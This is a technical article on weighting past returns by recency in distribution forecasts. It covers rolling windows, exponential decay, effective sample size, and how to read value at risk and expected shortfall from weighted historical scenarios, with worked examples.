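# Weighting past observations by recency in distribution forecasts: rolling windows and exponential decay

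## Using past observations as scenarios for the future

Recency weighting counts newer observations more than older ones when forecasting from past data. Banks and fund managers use it mainly to estimate how much a portfolio could lose over the next day or the next few weeks, so most of the research concerns daily returns on currencies, shares and bonds. The forecaster starts from a record of past changes, treats each change as a scenario that could happen again in the next period, and assigns it a probability. A rolling window splits the probability equally among the latest N observations and gives none to older ones. Exponential decay gives every observation some probability, which shrinks by the same factor with each step back in time.

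The result is a distribution forecast, which assigns a probability to every range of outcomes. A bank deciding how much capital to hold against losses needs to know how much it could lose in a day and how likely such losses are. A point forecast, such as "the portfolio should gain 0.03% tomorrow", would be of little help with that decision.

### From a list of returns to a distribution

Write x₁, …, xₙ for the past returns and w₁, …, wₙ for their weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. The weighted empirical distribution is

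F(x) = the sum of the weights wᵢ of all observations with xᵢ ≤ x.

The forecast probability of a return of −1% or worse is the sum of the weights on all past returns at or below −1%. F rises from 0 to 1 in steps, with a step at each past return equal in height to that return's weight. If all n weights equal 1/n, F is the ordinary empirical distribution, and the probability of an outcome is the share of past days on which it occurred.

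The table uses five invented daily returns, listed from worst to best, to show what the weights do. The recency weights are round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Return | Age in days | Equal weight | F with equal weights | Recency weight | F with recency weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| −1.0% | 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| +0.2% | 4 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
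| +0.5% | 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| +1.5% | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The two latest days brought the largest moves, one down and one up. Switching from equal weights to recency weights therefore raises both the chance of losing 1% or more tomorrow, from 40% to 55%, and the chance of gaining 1.5%, from 20% to 30%. It also lowers the average from −0.16% to −0.44%. Someone who reweights to update a view of risk may not notice that they are also adopting the recent average, which over a few days is mostly noise.

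Both sets of weights give zero probability to a loss above 2% because the record contains no such loss. Changing the weights only moves probability from one past outcome to another.

### Historical simulation, value at risk and expected shortfall

A real portfolio holds many assets whose prices move together. Historical simulation accounts for this by applying all the market moves of one past day at once to today's holdings. *Return to RiskMetrics* (Mina and Xiao, 2001), a handbook from the risk-software company RiskMetrics Group, gives the example of a portfolio worth $1,946,123, made up of one million euros in cash, 13,000 IBM shares, and a short position in call options on 20,000 IBM shares, meaning the investor has sold someone else the right to buy those shares at a fixed price. On 22 September 2000 the euro rose 3.74% and IBM rose 1.65%. With those moves applied to the current holdings,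 the cash gains $33,535, the shares gain $25,953, and the options, at the new share price and interest rate, lose $25,411. The scenario for that day is a profit of $34,078. The moves of 21 September give a profit of $3,947, and those of 20 September give $1,688.

Repeating this for every day in the record produces a list of possible profits and losses. Because each scenario takes all its moves from a single day, the list preserves any relationship between the euro and IBM. The plain version gives every day the same probability. *A Probabilistic Approach to Worst Case Scenarios* (Barone-Adesi, Bourgoin and Giannopoulos, 1997) describes this as selecting past changes from a uniform distribution. To make recent days count more, a forecaster changes the probabilities and keeps the same profits and losses.

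Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio is expected to exceed only with a stated small probability. Hendricks (1996) explains in *Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models Using Historical Data* that any VaR figure depends on the chosen length of time and probability. A one-day 1% VaR of $2 million means that the portfolio is expected to lose more than $2 million on about one trading day in a hundred. Many authors call the same figure a 99% VaR. Historical simulation needs no formula for the shape of the distribution. With 500 equally weighted days, 1% of the record is five days, so Hendricks takes the sixth largest loss as the 1% VaR.

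Losses can exceed VaR. Hendricks tested twelve VaR methods on 1,000 randomly chosen currency portfolios from 1983 to 1994. For most of the methods, the worst 1% of losses, measured against the day's VaR forecast, were on average 30 to 40% larger than the forecast. Expected shortfall (ES) takes the size of such losses into account by averaging the losses over the worst x% of outcomes. In the five-return example, the average loss over the worst 40% of outcomes is 1.5% with equal weights and 2.0% with the recency weights, because the recency weights give the single loss of 2% at least 40% of the total weight.

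### What equal weights take for granted

Giving every past day the same probability makes sense if returns are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from one unchanging distribution and that one day's return carries no information about the next. By the law of large numbers, the share of days on which an outcome occurred in a long record is then close to its true probability. Meucci (2011), in *The Prayer*, a guide to portfolio modelling, summarises the justification as "i.i.d. history repeats itself". Under this assumption, the order of the days does not affect the forecast.

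Mina and Xiao list independence among the assumptions of historical simulation, while Hendricks writes that the method does not need it. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. If the long-run distribution of returns is stable, a long, equally weighted record will give a VaR that losses exceed at about the right rate over many years, even when returns on different days are dependent. But that VaR can still be badly wrong for the next day, which is the day being forecast.

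Volatility clustering has this effect. In most financial markets, large moves in either direction tend to follow large moves, and quiet days tend to follow quiet days. Meucci's simplest test for an i.i.d. series is to plot each value against earlier ones and check whether the cloud of points is round. Daily share returns often pass this test despite the dependence, because the direction of one day's return is a poor guide to the direction of the next. Plotting absolute returns instead shows the dependence.

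When volatility clusters, an equally weighted forecast can be right on average but wrong in both turbulent and calm spells. Suppose that returns follow a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5% on four-fifths of days and 2% on the rest, and that the turbulent days come in long spells. Weighting a long record equally gives a 1% VaR of 3.29%. Losses exceed that figure on the intended 1% of days overall, but on 5% of days in turbulent spells and almost never in calm ones. The correct figures would be 4.65% in turbulence and 1.16% in calm.

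Shortening the window has limited benefit. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw consider three extreme losses in one week. With a 250-day window and equal weights, the 1% VaR may stay at the same high level for a year, even if the market calms, because the three days keep their full weight until they leave the window.

Unlike clustering, gradual drift is incompatible with a distribution that stays the same in the long run. A company that pays off its debts over ten years will usually have a steadier share price at the end than at the beginning, and no single date divides the old behaviour from the new. A structural break is an abrupt and lasting change in the process that generates the data. When a central bank gives up a fixed exchange rate, for example, the earlier years of tiny daily movements reflect a policy that no longer exists.

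Turbulent spells recur, so losses from the last bad one remain useful evidence of how bad the next could be, even if they deserve little weight on a calm day. After a true break, when the market has changed for good, earlier observations are misleading at any weight. Recency weighting is a crude rule because it depends only on an observation's age and treats both situations alike. But when volatility jumps, nobody can tell on the day whether it is a passing spell or a lasting break.

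### Old data against few data

Throwing away the old data leaves very few extreme losses in the record, because a loss beyond the 1% VaR happens on only about one day in a hundred. The table below shows the number of such losses expected in each of the four window lengths that Hendricks used for historical simulation, on the generous assumption that the days are independent and the distribution does not change.

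| Window, in trading days | Expected losses beyond the true 1% VaR | Chance that the window contains none |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1.25 | 28% |
| 250 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 500 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1,250 | 12.5 | below 0.001% |

A half-year window would have a more than one-in-four chance of containing no loss of the kind being forecast. Clustering makes this worse, because a short window can fall entirely within a calm period. Even with 250 days of data, Boudoukh and colleagues point out, a 1% VaR uses only the third-lowest return and its rank. One new bad day can therefore change the estimate a lot, and Hendricks found very abrupt shifts when he plotted the 125-day version for a single currency portfolio.

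Longer horizons leave even fewer observations. As Mina and Xiao note, two years of daily returns contain only 24 separate one-month returns, too few for a reliable estimate. Using overlapping months does not help, because one large daily move then appears in many of the monthly returns, and the larger sample contains no more information.

Exponential decay reduces the conflict between favoring recent data and keeping enough of it, but doesn't remove it. No observation drops out abruptly, but the faster the weights shrink, the fewer days carry most of the probability. Hendricks describes reliance on recent data as a reduction in the effective sample size. In the limiting case, only yesterday's observation would be left. For a horizon of a day or a week, Mina and Xiao advise using the shortest history that still gives enough information for reliable estimation. This is sensible but hard to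 apply, because how much is enough depends not only on how far into the tail the forecast has to reach but also on how fast the market is changing, which the forecaster doesn't know.

### Where the idea came from

By the mid-1990s banks had two popular ways of estimating VaR, each addressing a different half of the problem. In October 1994 J.P. Morgan published its internal method, RiskMetrics, with free data on roughly twenty markets. RiskMetrics estimates volatility, the standard deviation of returns, with exponentially declining weights, so the estimate responds quickly when markets become more volatile. It then converts volatility to VaR by assuming a normal distribution, under which the 1% VaR is always 2.33 times the volatility. This lets every observation contribute to the estimate of the tail. But market returns have fat tails, meaning that extreme days are more common than a normal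 distribution implies.

Historical simulation, the rival to the RiskMetrics method, took the tail of the distribution directly from past data, however fat it was, but gave every day in the window the same weight. Boudoukh and colleagues observed that users of historical simulation also often went back as far as five years, while the RiskMetrics weights effectively drew on less than a year of daily data.

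In the late 1990s, they proposed combining the two. They kept the actual past returns, gave them exponentially declining weights, and read the VaR from the weighted distribution. They called this the hybrid approach, and it is also known as the BRW method, after their initials. A bank that already ran historical simulation had to add little more than a column of weights, and the three economists stressed that the improvement took almost no extra computing or programming effort.

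Attilio Meucci, a specialist in portfolio risk, later developed a general method for choosing scenario probabilities. *Fully Flexible Views* (Meucci, 2008) shows how to build a user's opinions about the market into a set of scenarios by changing the scenarios' probabilities, without repricing the holdings. *Historical Scenarios with Fully Flexible Probabilities* (Meucci, 2010) applies this method to historical data, letting the weight of a past day depend on its date and on the state of the market at the time. The method treats recency as one of several reasons to give some days more weight than others. In Valls's *Computes the Call Price*, a version of Meucci's program written in R, the user switches between a rolling window, exponential smoothing and market conditions by changing one number.

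Sebastian and Gebbie (2019), in *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets*, apply the same framework to dividing money among asset classes. They credit the exponentially decayed version to Boudoukh and colleagues. They criticize the rolling window for reacting slowly when risk changes and for being abrupt, since it gives each past return either full weight or none.

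## Building the weights

Each scheme needs only one number from the forecaster: a window length N or a decay factor λ. A formula then turns that number into a probability for every past day. Write k for an observation's age in trading days, with k = 0 for the newest. In a rolling window of N days, the weights are

w(k) = 1/N for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1, and w(k) = 0 for anything older.

Exponential decay starts from raw weights of 1 for the newest observation, λ for the one before it, λ² for the next, and so on. These do not add up to 1, so the forecaster divides each of them by their total. For K observations the total is 1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(K−1). Multiplying this sum by λ and subtracting the result from the original cancels every term except 1 and λ^K, so the total equals (1 − λ^K)/(1 − λ). Dividing by it gives

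w(k) = λ^k × (1 − λ)/(1 − λ^K) for k = 0, 1, …, K − 1.

The fraction is the normalising constant. With λ = 0.9 and four observations, the raw weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, which total 3.439, so the final weights are 29.08%, 26.17%, 23.55% and 21.20%. With a long record, λ^K is practically zero and the constant shrinks to 1 − λ, so a decay factor of 0.94 puts 6% of the probability on the newest day.

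The weights change every trading day. In a rolling window, the new observation enters at 1/N and the oldest falls from 1/N to zero. Under exponential decay with a long record, the forecaster multiplies every existing weight by λ and gives the new observation 1 − λ. A short record needs a correction. *A Simple Method for Predicting Covariance Matrices of Financial Returns* (Johansson, Ogut and colleagues, 2023) gives one for forecasts of how assets move together. If the new observation is the Kth in the record, its weight is (1 − λ)/(1 − λ^K), and the forecaster multiplies each older weight by (λ − λ^K)/(1 − λ^K). With λ = 0.94, the eleventh observation starts at 12%, twice the 6% it would get in a long record.

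### Decay factor, half-life and continuous rate

Few people have a feel for the difference between λ = 0.97 and λ = 0.98, so many authors state the speed of decay as a half-life instead. Setting λ^h equal to one half and solving for h gives

h = ln 0.5 / ln λ, and in the other direction λ = 0.5^(1/h).

Johansson and colleagues give the example of λ = 0.94, the value in RiskMetrics, which corresponds to a half-life of about 11 days.

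With a long record, the newest m observations together have a share 1 − λ^m of the total weight. This share is one half when m equals the half-life. With a half-life of 11 days, an 11-day-old observation therefore has half the weight of today's, and the latest 11 days together have half of the total weight.

A third convention uses the continuous rate c = ln 2 / h, which equals −ln λ. The raw weight is then e^(−ck), which equals λ^k. The function *exp_decay* in ffp (2022), an R package for scenario probabilities, takes this rate as its input. In its documentation, a rate of 0.0166 corresponds to a half-life of about 42 trading days, or two months. The decay factor is then e^(−0.0166), or about 0.9835. When decay is slow, λ is close to 1 − c, which is 0.9834 here, so 1 − c can serve as a quick check.

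### Mean age and effective number of observations

The mean age of a set of weights is the weighted average age of the observations. It is one of two summary measures, and it shows how out of date the forecast's evidence is. A rolling window of N observations gives equal weight to ages 0 to N − 1, so its mean age is (N − 1)/2.

With exponential decay and a long record, the newest observation has age 0 and weight 1 − λ. The older observations have total weight λ and follow the same pattern of weights shifted back by one day, so their mean age is m + 1, where m is the mean age of the whole record. Hence m = λ(m + 1), which gives m = λ/(1 − λ), or 15.7 days for λ = 0.94. The mean age exceeds the half-life because a few very old observations pull the average up.

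The effective number of observations measures noise. Suppose returns are independent and all have the same variance σ². An equally weighted average of n returns has variance σ²/n, while a weighted average has variance σ² times the sum of the squared weights. The two are equal when

n = 1 / (the sum of w(k)² over all observations).

The same formula applies to the estimated probability of a loss beyond some fixed limit, because that estimate is also a weighted average, of ones for the days with such a loss and zeros for the others. (Quantiles in the far tail need more care, as the next section explains.)

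For a rolling window, the effective number is N. For exponential decay, the shifting argument also gives the sum of squared weights, Q. The newest observation contributes (1 − λ)² and the older ones contribute λ²Q, so Q = (1 − λ)² + λ²Q. Solving for Q gives (1 − λ)/(1 + λ). The effective number is the reciprocal, (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), which is about 32 for λ = 0.94.

The effective number of observations is calculated as if the distribution never changed, the case in which equal weights on the entire record are best. It measures how much precision recency weighting gives up, but not how much the forecast gains from playing down stale data.

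The effective number is still a better guide than the length of the record. With λ = 0.94, extending the record from one year to ten leaves the effective number at 32. This matters especially for portfolios with many assets. Edén Wallberg and Karolin (2026) warn in *Simple Portfolios that Deliver Consistent Decent Returns* that a window with too few days for the number of assets makes some portfolios look risk-free when they are not. With 100 assets and 99 days, for instance, some combination of long and short positions always has a return of zero on all 99 days. They add that exponential decay avoids the problem if the whole record is much longer than the number of assets.

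That is true only in a narrow sense. With λ = 0.94, the latest 99 days carry 99.8% of the weight, however long the record. The estimated volatility of the same combination of positions would no longer be zero, but if returns were independent with constant volatility, it would be less than a twentieth of the true value. An investor looking for the safest portfolio would still tend to choose that combination.

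### Matching a window to a decay rate

How long a rolling window corresponds to a given λ? Equating the mean ages, (N − 1)/2 = λ/(1 − λ), gives

N = (1 + λ)/(1 − λ).

This is also the effective number under exponential decay, so a single choice of N matches the two schemes on both staleness and noise. If the window and decay rate don't match, comparing them mixes the effect of the weights' shape with the effect of the amount of data. For example, decaying weights may respond faster only because they effectively use fewer observations.

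The table applies the formulas to four common decay factors, assuming a long record. Ages and half-lives are in trading days.

| λ | Half-life | Continuous rate | Weight on newest day | Mean age | Effective number, and matching window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 11.2 | 0.0619 | 6% | 15.7 | 32 |
| 0.97 | 22.8 | 0.0305 | 3% | 32.3 | 66 |
| 0.98 | 34.3 | 0.0202 | 2% | 49 | 99 |
| 0.99 | 69.0 | 0.0101 | 1% | 99 | 199 |

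The effective number of observations under exponential decay is close to 2/c, or 2.9 half-lives. Setting λ = (N − 1)/(N + 1) matches the effective number to a window of N observations, and the half-life is then about 35% of the window length. A 250-day window therefore matches a half-life of 87 days. A half-life of 250 days would give an effective 721 observations, so it isn't equivalent to a 250-day window even though both settings are "250".

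Published window and decay settings vary in how closely their effective numbers of observations match. Sebastian and Gebbie illustrate the two schemes with a 60-month window and a 24-month half-life, which has an effective number of 69 months given enough history, so the comparison is reasonably even. The program by Valls offers a window of 504 days or decay at a continuous rate of 0.0166, which has an effective number of only about 120 days. Switching from one option to the other would cause a much larger change than the shape of the weights alone could.

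Exponential decay and a rolling window weight observations differently even when they have the same mean age and effective number of observations. The newest day gets almost twice as much weight under exponential decay as in the matching window (6% against 3.1% for λ = 0.94). Exponential decay gives more weight to observations up to about one half-life old and less to those between there and the end of the window. It also puts about 13.5% of the weight on days too old to be in the window.

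### Cutting off the record

The simple formulas assume that the record goes back far enough for the remaining weights to be negligible. Many risk systems store only about a year of scenarios. With K = 250, the lost observations would have held λ^250 of the weight. This share is small when decay is fast (0.05% for λ = 0.97 and 0.6% for λ = 0.98), but it rises to 8.1% for λ = 0.99.

The normalising constant spreads that 8.1% over the days that remain, in proportion to their weights. The newest day rises from 1% to 1.09%, and the ratio between neighbouring days, and so the half-life, stays at its old value. The effective number becomes

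(1 + λ)/(1 − λ) × (1 − λ^K)/(1 + λ^K),

which is 169 instead of 199. The mean age falls further, from 99 days to 77. As a result, no single window matches the weights on both counts any more. A 155-day window has the same mean age, while a 169-day window has the same effective number.

Measuring the record in half-lives shows how much data is needed. A record of one half-life gives only a third of the effective number of observations that a long record would give, two half-lives give 60%, and seven give more than 98%. Edén Wallberg and Karolin report that half-lives in use range up to several hundred days. Seven half-lives is about four months of data for a half-life of 11 days and about seven years for a half-life of 250 days.

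When the record is much shorter, exponential decay gives weights closer to equal than its half-life suggests. The backtest by Sebastian and Gebbie begins with five years of monthly returns. With a 24-month half-life, that first sample has an effective number of 48, which rises towards 69 as months are added. A forecaster who keeps the half-life fixed may think the method stays constant during such a test, but its precision and the weighted mean age of its observations both change.

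### Meucci's effective number of scenarios

Meucci measures the same thing differently. As Sebastian and Gebbie set it out, his effective number of scenarios is

exp(−the sum of w(k) × ln w(k) over all observations).

The sum, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they spread the probability. The result is n if all n weights are equal and 1 if one observation has all the weight. The sum-of-squares measure has the same limits, and the two measures also agree for any rolling window. If the nonzero weights are unequal, the entropy measure is always larger. For the weights of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% in the five-return example, it gives 4.0, while the sum of squares gives 3.5.

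To see why, take an observation with a weight of 5%. If every observation had that weight, there would be 1/0.05 = 20 of them. Each observation in the record implies a number of this kind, 1/w(k), and the effective number is an average of them, using the weights w(k). The measures differ in the type of average:

- The ordinary average gives the plain count of observations with a positive weight.
- The geometric average, which works through logarithms, gives Meucci's figure.
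- The harmonic average, which works through reciprocals, gives 1 divided by the sum of squared weights.

The harmonic average is the most sensitive to small values, which here come from the most heavily weighted days. For λ = 0.99 and a 250-day record, the three results are 250, 199 and 169.

With a long record, the entropy of exponentially decaying weights is −ln(1 − λ) − λ ln λ/(1 − λ). Meucci's figure is the exponential of this entropy. For slow decay, it is close to e/c, or 3.9 half-lives, compared with 2.9 for the figure based on the sum of squares. Meucci's figure is therefore about 36% larger for the same weights, at 44 instead of 32 for λ = 0.94 and 270 instead of 199 for λ = 0.99. With a 250-day cut-off, the entropy-based figure for λ = 0.99 is also 199, so the two results are easy to confuse.

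Both formulas are valid. Martino and Elvira (2026), in *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, study such formulas for importance sampling, which draws random samples from one distribution and reweights them to represent another. They connect the formulas in the literature to two families of entropy and prove that every member of one large family, which includes both measures above, meets all the theoretical conditions they consider desirable. The choice between the two measures therefore has to depend on the purpose.

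The sum of squares is the right measure for judging the noise in an average or a probability, because it comes directly from the variance. Using the entropy figure of 270 in place of 199 would make the standard error about 14% too small. Sebastian and Gebbie use the entropy figure for another purpose, to combine several sets of probabilities, each based on a different economic indicator, and give more influence to sets that spread their probability widely. Only the relative sizes matter there, so a measure that is too high by the same proportion for every set would not affect the combination.

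Software documentation often mentions the choice of formula only in the details. Both ffp and skfolio, a Python library for portfolio construction, use entropy to calculate the effective number of scenarios. In one version of pyvallocation, another Python library, the function *compute_effective_number_scenarios* returns 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. In another version, it returns the entropy figure, and a separate function provides the sum-of-squares figure. Moving a risk report from the first version to the second would raise the effective number by about a third with no change in the data or the weights.

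### Common errors

Most mistakes in building the weights still produce positive numbers that add up to 1, so a routine check will not catch them. Several come from the symbol λ, which is the decay factor here, the continuous rate in ffp, and the length of the rolling window in Sebastian and Gebbie. If a user enters a decay factor of 0.94 as the rate in ffp, the half-life is about three-quarters of a day instead of 11 days, the newest observation gets 61% of the weight, and the effective number of observations is 2.3. The opposite mistake is worse, because a rate of 0.0166 entered as a decay factor puts more than 98% of the weight on the newest day.

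A decay factor applies per observation, so its speed in calendar time depends on the data frequency. A λ of 0.94 gives a half-life of 11 days with daily returns and 11 months with monthly ones. The half-life setting in pyvallocation also counts observations, so 24 means two years with monthly data and about five weeks with daily data. To keep the same calendar half-life when switching from daily to monthly data, the forecaster must raise the daily factor to the power of 21, the usual number of trading days in a month, which turns 0.99 into 0.81. Ages measured in calendar days must also be converted to trading days before a daily factor is applied, since 42 calendar days contain only about 29 trading days.

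Forgetting to renormalise causes the largest errors when the record is short. If a forecaster applies the long-record weights (1 − λ)λ^k with λ = 0.99 to a share that has traded for only 100 days, the weights add up to 63%. The estimated volatility is then about 20% too low, assuming volatility was steady and the average return was close to zero. VaR is also too low, because a forecaster who adds up weights from the worst loss until they reach 1% has covered 1.6% of the probability once the weights are rescaled to sum to 100%. Deleting days with missing prices creates the same problem on a smaller scale. The safest method is to calculate the raw weights for the remaining observations and divide each by their total, as pyvallocation does.

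Edén Wallberg and Karolin give a convenient rule for daily updating, which multiplies yesterday's estimate by λ and adds 1 − λ times the new value. The rule suits a long record, but if a program starts it from a single day's value, that day gets too much weight even though the weights still sum to one. With λ = 0.99, the first day still has 37% of the weight after 100 updates, when it should have about 0.6%.

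A longer half-life gives recent data less weight. With a long monthly record, the latest year has half the total weight under a 12-month half-life and only 29% under a 24-month one. Sebastian and Gebbie state the decay formula correctly but then describe its effect backwards: "The higher the half-life, the higher the weight to recent data." A manager who followed that sentence and lengthened the half-life to make a forecast more responsive would make it slower to respond.

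The order of the data can have the same effect. In Valls's program, the returns run from oldest to newest. The exponential option correctly gives the last row the most weight, but the rolling-window option puts its equal weights on the first 504 rows, which are the oldest. Edén Wallberg and Karolin's notation could cause a similar mistake. Their subscript stands for an observation's age in the weight formula but for its date in the matrix of weights, so a programmer who copied both literally would give the oldest return the largest weight. Printing each weight next to its date exposes either mistake.

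## Reading quantiles and tail averages from weighted observations

With equal weights, a forecaster finds VaR by counting down a list of losses sorted from largest to smallest. Counting doesn't work when the weights differ, because the third-worst day may have 2% of the probability or 0.2%. The BRW method instead keeps a running total of the weights.

### The BRW procedure

Boudoukh and colleagues set out three steps:

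1. Give each of the latest K returns its exponentially decaying weight.
2. Sort the returns from worst to best, keeping each weight with its return.
3. Starting from the worst return, add up the weights until the total reaches the chosen probability, interpolating in a straight line between neighbouring points.

Their example uses λ = 0.98 and K = 100 to find the 5% VaR on two dates, 25 trading days apart. No extreme return occurs in between, so the six worst returns are the same on both dates but 25 trading days older on the second.

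| Return | Age, first date | Weight | Running total | Age, 25 days later | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.30% | 2 | 2.21% | 2.21% | 27 | 1.34% | 1.34% |
| −2.90% | 1 | 2.26% | 4.47% | 26 | 1.36% | 2.70% |
| −2.70% | 64 | 0.63% | 5.11% | 89 | 0.38% | 3.08% |
| −2.50% | 44 | 0.95% | 6.05% | 69 | 0.57% | 3.65% |
| −2.40% | 4 | 2.13% | 8.18% | 29 | 1.28% | 4.94% |
| −2.30% | 29 | 1.28% | 9.47% | 54 | 0.77% | 5.71% |

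On the first date, the two worst losses are days old and together have 4.47% of the weight. Over the next 25 days they lose about 40% of that weight, so the running total reaches 5% further down the list and the VaR falls from 2.63% to 2.34%. With equal weights of 1%, the VaR is 2.35% on both dates.

These three figures come from a convention about where each return sits in the distribution, and none of them is a return in the table. Boudoukh and colleagues put half of a return's weight to its left and half to its right, so the return of −2.70% sits at 4.47% plus half of 0.63%, or about 4.79%. Their calculation uses −2.60% because it is the midpoint between −2.70% and the next return, −2.50%. At that midpoint, all the weight of −2.70% lies to the left and all the weight of −2.50% to the right, so the running total is 5.11%. The target of 5% is about two-thirds of the way from 4.79% to 5.11%,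 so the VaR is about two-thirds of the way from 2.70% to 2.60%.

On the second date, the running total of the weights is 4.94% at −2.35%, halfway between −2.40% and −2.30%, and about 5.32% at −2.30%. The 5% target is about a sixth of the way from the first total to the second, so the VaR is 2.34%. With equal weights, the running total is 4.5% at −2.40% and 5.5% at −2.30%, so the 5% VaR is the midpoint, 2.35%.

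Other versions of the method give different answers from the same weights. Pritsker (2001), in *The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation*, proves his main results for a version without interpolation, which takes the first return at which the running total reaches the target. ActiveViam, a software company, describes a third version in the documentation of its Atoti Market Risk system. It interpolates between the two ranked scenarios whose running totals lie on either side of the target, with no mention of half-weights. Applied to the example, the three rules give these 5% VaRs:

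| Rule | First date | 25 days later | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-weights, interpolated | 2.63% | 2.34% | 2.35% |
| First return to reach 5% | 2.70% | 2.30% | 2.40% |
| Full weights, interpolated | 2.73% | 2.39% | 2.40% |

Akinshin (2023), in *Weighted quantile estimators*, objects to quantile estimators that use only one or two of the sorted values, because a tiny change in a weight can make the estimate jump. He takes the values 0, 1 and 100, gives the outer two equal weight, and computes the median with several R packages. Three of them return 100 when the middle value has zero weight and 1 when its weight is 0.00001. Recency weights change every day, so such a jump can be mistaken for a change in risk.

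Akinshin's remedy is to average the sorted values over a band of probabilities whose width is 1 divided by the effective number of observations. On the first date of the example, the effective number is 76, the band runs from 4.9% to 6.3%, and one common form of his estimator gives a VaR of 2.51%. The averaging works less well far out in the tail. For a 1% VaR with λ = 0.94, the band would run from about 1% to 4%, so the estimate would mostly reflect losses milder than the 1% VaR.

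### Expected shortfall from the same weights

Call the sorted losses ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, with the largest first, and their weights w₁, w₂, …. Let p be the tail probability and m the number of worst losses whose full weights fit within p. Then

ES = [w₁ℓ₁ + … + wₘℓₘ + (p − w₁ − … − wₘ) × ℓₘ₊₁] / p.

The last term in the brackets includes only the part of the boundary observation's weight needed to reach the tail probability. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) recommends this definition, which is applied here to weighted data.

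On the first date in the BRW example, the 5% tail includes the full 2.21% weight on the 3.30% loss, the full 2.26% weight on the 2.90% loss, and 0.53 percentage points of the 0.63% weight on the 2.70% loss. The weighted ES is 3.06% on the first date and 2.81% on the second, while the equal-weight ES is 2.76% on both. By the second date, the weighted VaR has fallen just below the equal-weight VaR, but the weighted ES is still above the equal-weight ES because the two largest losses each still have more than 1% of the weight.

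Even with equal weights, the tail boundary rarely falls exactly between two observations. The worst 2.5% of a 250-day record contains 6.25 observations, so the expected shortfall gives a weight of 16% to each of the six worst losses and 4% to the seventh (Aichele, Cialenco and colleagues, 2026, *Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios*).

A common shortcut for estimating ES is to average only the losses beyond the VaR. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) does this for ordinary historical simulation, and ActiveViam's documentation describes its weighted ES in the same way. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, warn that this average is not, in general, equal to the ES.

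The shortcut is riskier with decaying weights. Suppose the three worst losses are 10%, 3% and 2.9%, the first two have weights of 0.60% and 0.41%, and λ = 0.97. Without interpolation, the 1% VaR is 3%. Only the 10% loss lies beyond it, so the shortcut gives an ES of 10%. After one quiet day, the first two weights add up to 0.98%, so the VaR falls to 2.9%. The average now includes the 3% loss, and the shortcut gives an ES of 7.2%. Splitting the boundary observation instead gives an ES of 7.2% before the quiet day and 7.1% after it.

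### How noisy a weighted quantile is

The standard error of a weighted quantile follows in two steps from the effective number of observations, n_eff. Suppose the returns are independent draws from one distribution with true p-quantile q. The estimated probability of a return at or below q is a weighted average of ones and zeros, each with variance p(1 − p), so its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n_eff).

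The second step converts an error in probability into an error in returns. Near q the distribution function rises at a rate equal to the density f(q), so an error of δ in probability moves the estimated quantile by about δ/f(q). The standard error of the quantile is therefore approximately

√(p(1 − p)/n_eff) / f(q).

In the tail, f(q) is small, so a small error in probability becomes a large error in the VaR. The table shows the standard error as a percentage of the VaR. The last column uses Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has much fatter tails than the normal.

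| Effective observations | 5% VaR, normal | 1% VaR, normal | 1% VaR, Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 5% | 10% |
| 199 (λ = 0.99) | 9% | 11% | 22% |
| 32 (λ = 0.94) | 23% | 28% | 54% |

The bottom row is only a rough guide. With 32 effective observations, the standard error of the estimated tail probability is about 1.7 percentage points, which is larger than the 1% being estimated. The density changes a lot over that range, so the straight-line conversion is inaccurate.

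Jang and Candès (2023) prove a more general version of the formula in *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression*, for observations weighted by their closeness to a point of interest. It reduces to the one above when the weights are unrelated to the outcomes. In their simulations, confidence intervals for the 20%, 50% and 70% quantiles were usually reliable with ten or more effective observations. Jang and Candès caution that extreme quantiles need more. On average, two out of ten observations fall below the 20% quantile, but it takes 200 observations to get two below the 1% quantile.

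For the 5% VaR in the BRW example, the normal approximation gives a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, while the choice of interpolation rule changes the estimate by at most about 0.2 points. Using the same rule throughout matters more than which rule is chosen.

Real returns are not independent, so the errors are usually larger than the formula suggests, and they can also be biased in one direction. Aichele and colleagues found that using overlapping ten-day returns, in which neighbouring observations share nine of their ten days, systematically lowered ES estimates. The estimated capital should cover losses at a tail probability of 2.5%, and a higher probability means weaker protection. In market data, switching from separate to overlapping returns roughly doubled the median probability.

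### When a single day sets the forecast

If one observation's weight exceeds the tail probability, that observation can fill the whole tail. With λ = 0.97, the newest day has 3% of the weight. If that day's loss is the worst on record, it becomes the 1% VaR, and it would also be the 2% or 3% VaR under the rule without interpolation. The ES is the same number, so the bank learns nothing about the tail beyond the size of its worst loss. Sarykalin and colleagues show this with four equally likely scenarios and a tail probability of one-eighth, where the worst scenario alone more than fills the tail. Without interpolation, the 1% VaR stays at that day's loss until its weight drops below 1%, 37 trading days later, unless a larger loss arrives first.

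Pritsker points out that a decay factor of 0.99 has the same effect in a 250-day record, because the newest day then has just over 1% of the weight. The original half-weight rule reduces this effect by placing the worst return at a cumulative weight of half its own, or 0.54%, so the 1% VaR lies about 42% of the way from the largest loss to the second largest. At λ = 0.97, half the weight is still 1.5% and there is no worse return to interpolate towards, so the largest loss is the VaR under either rule.

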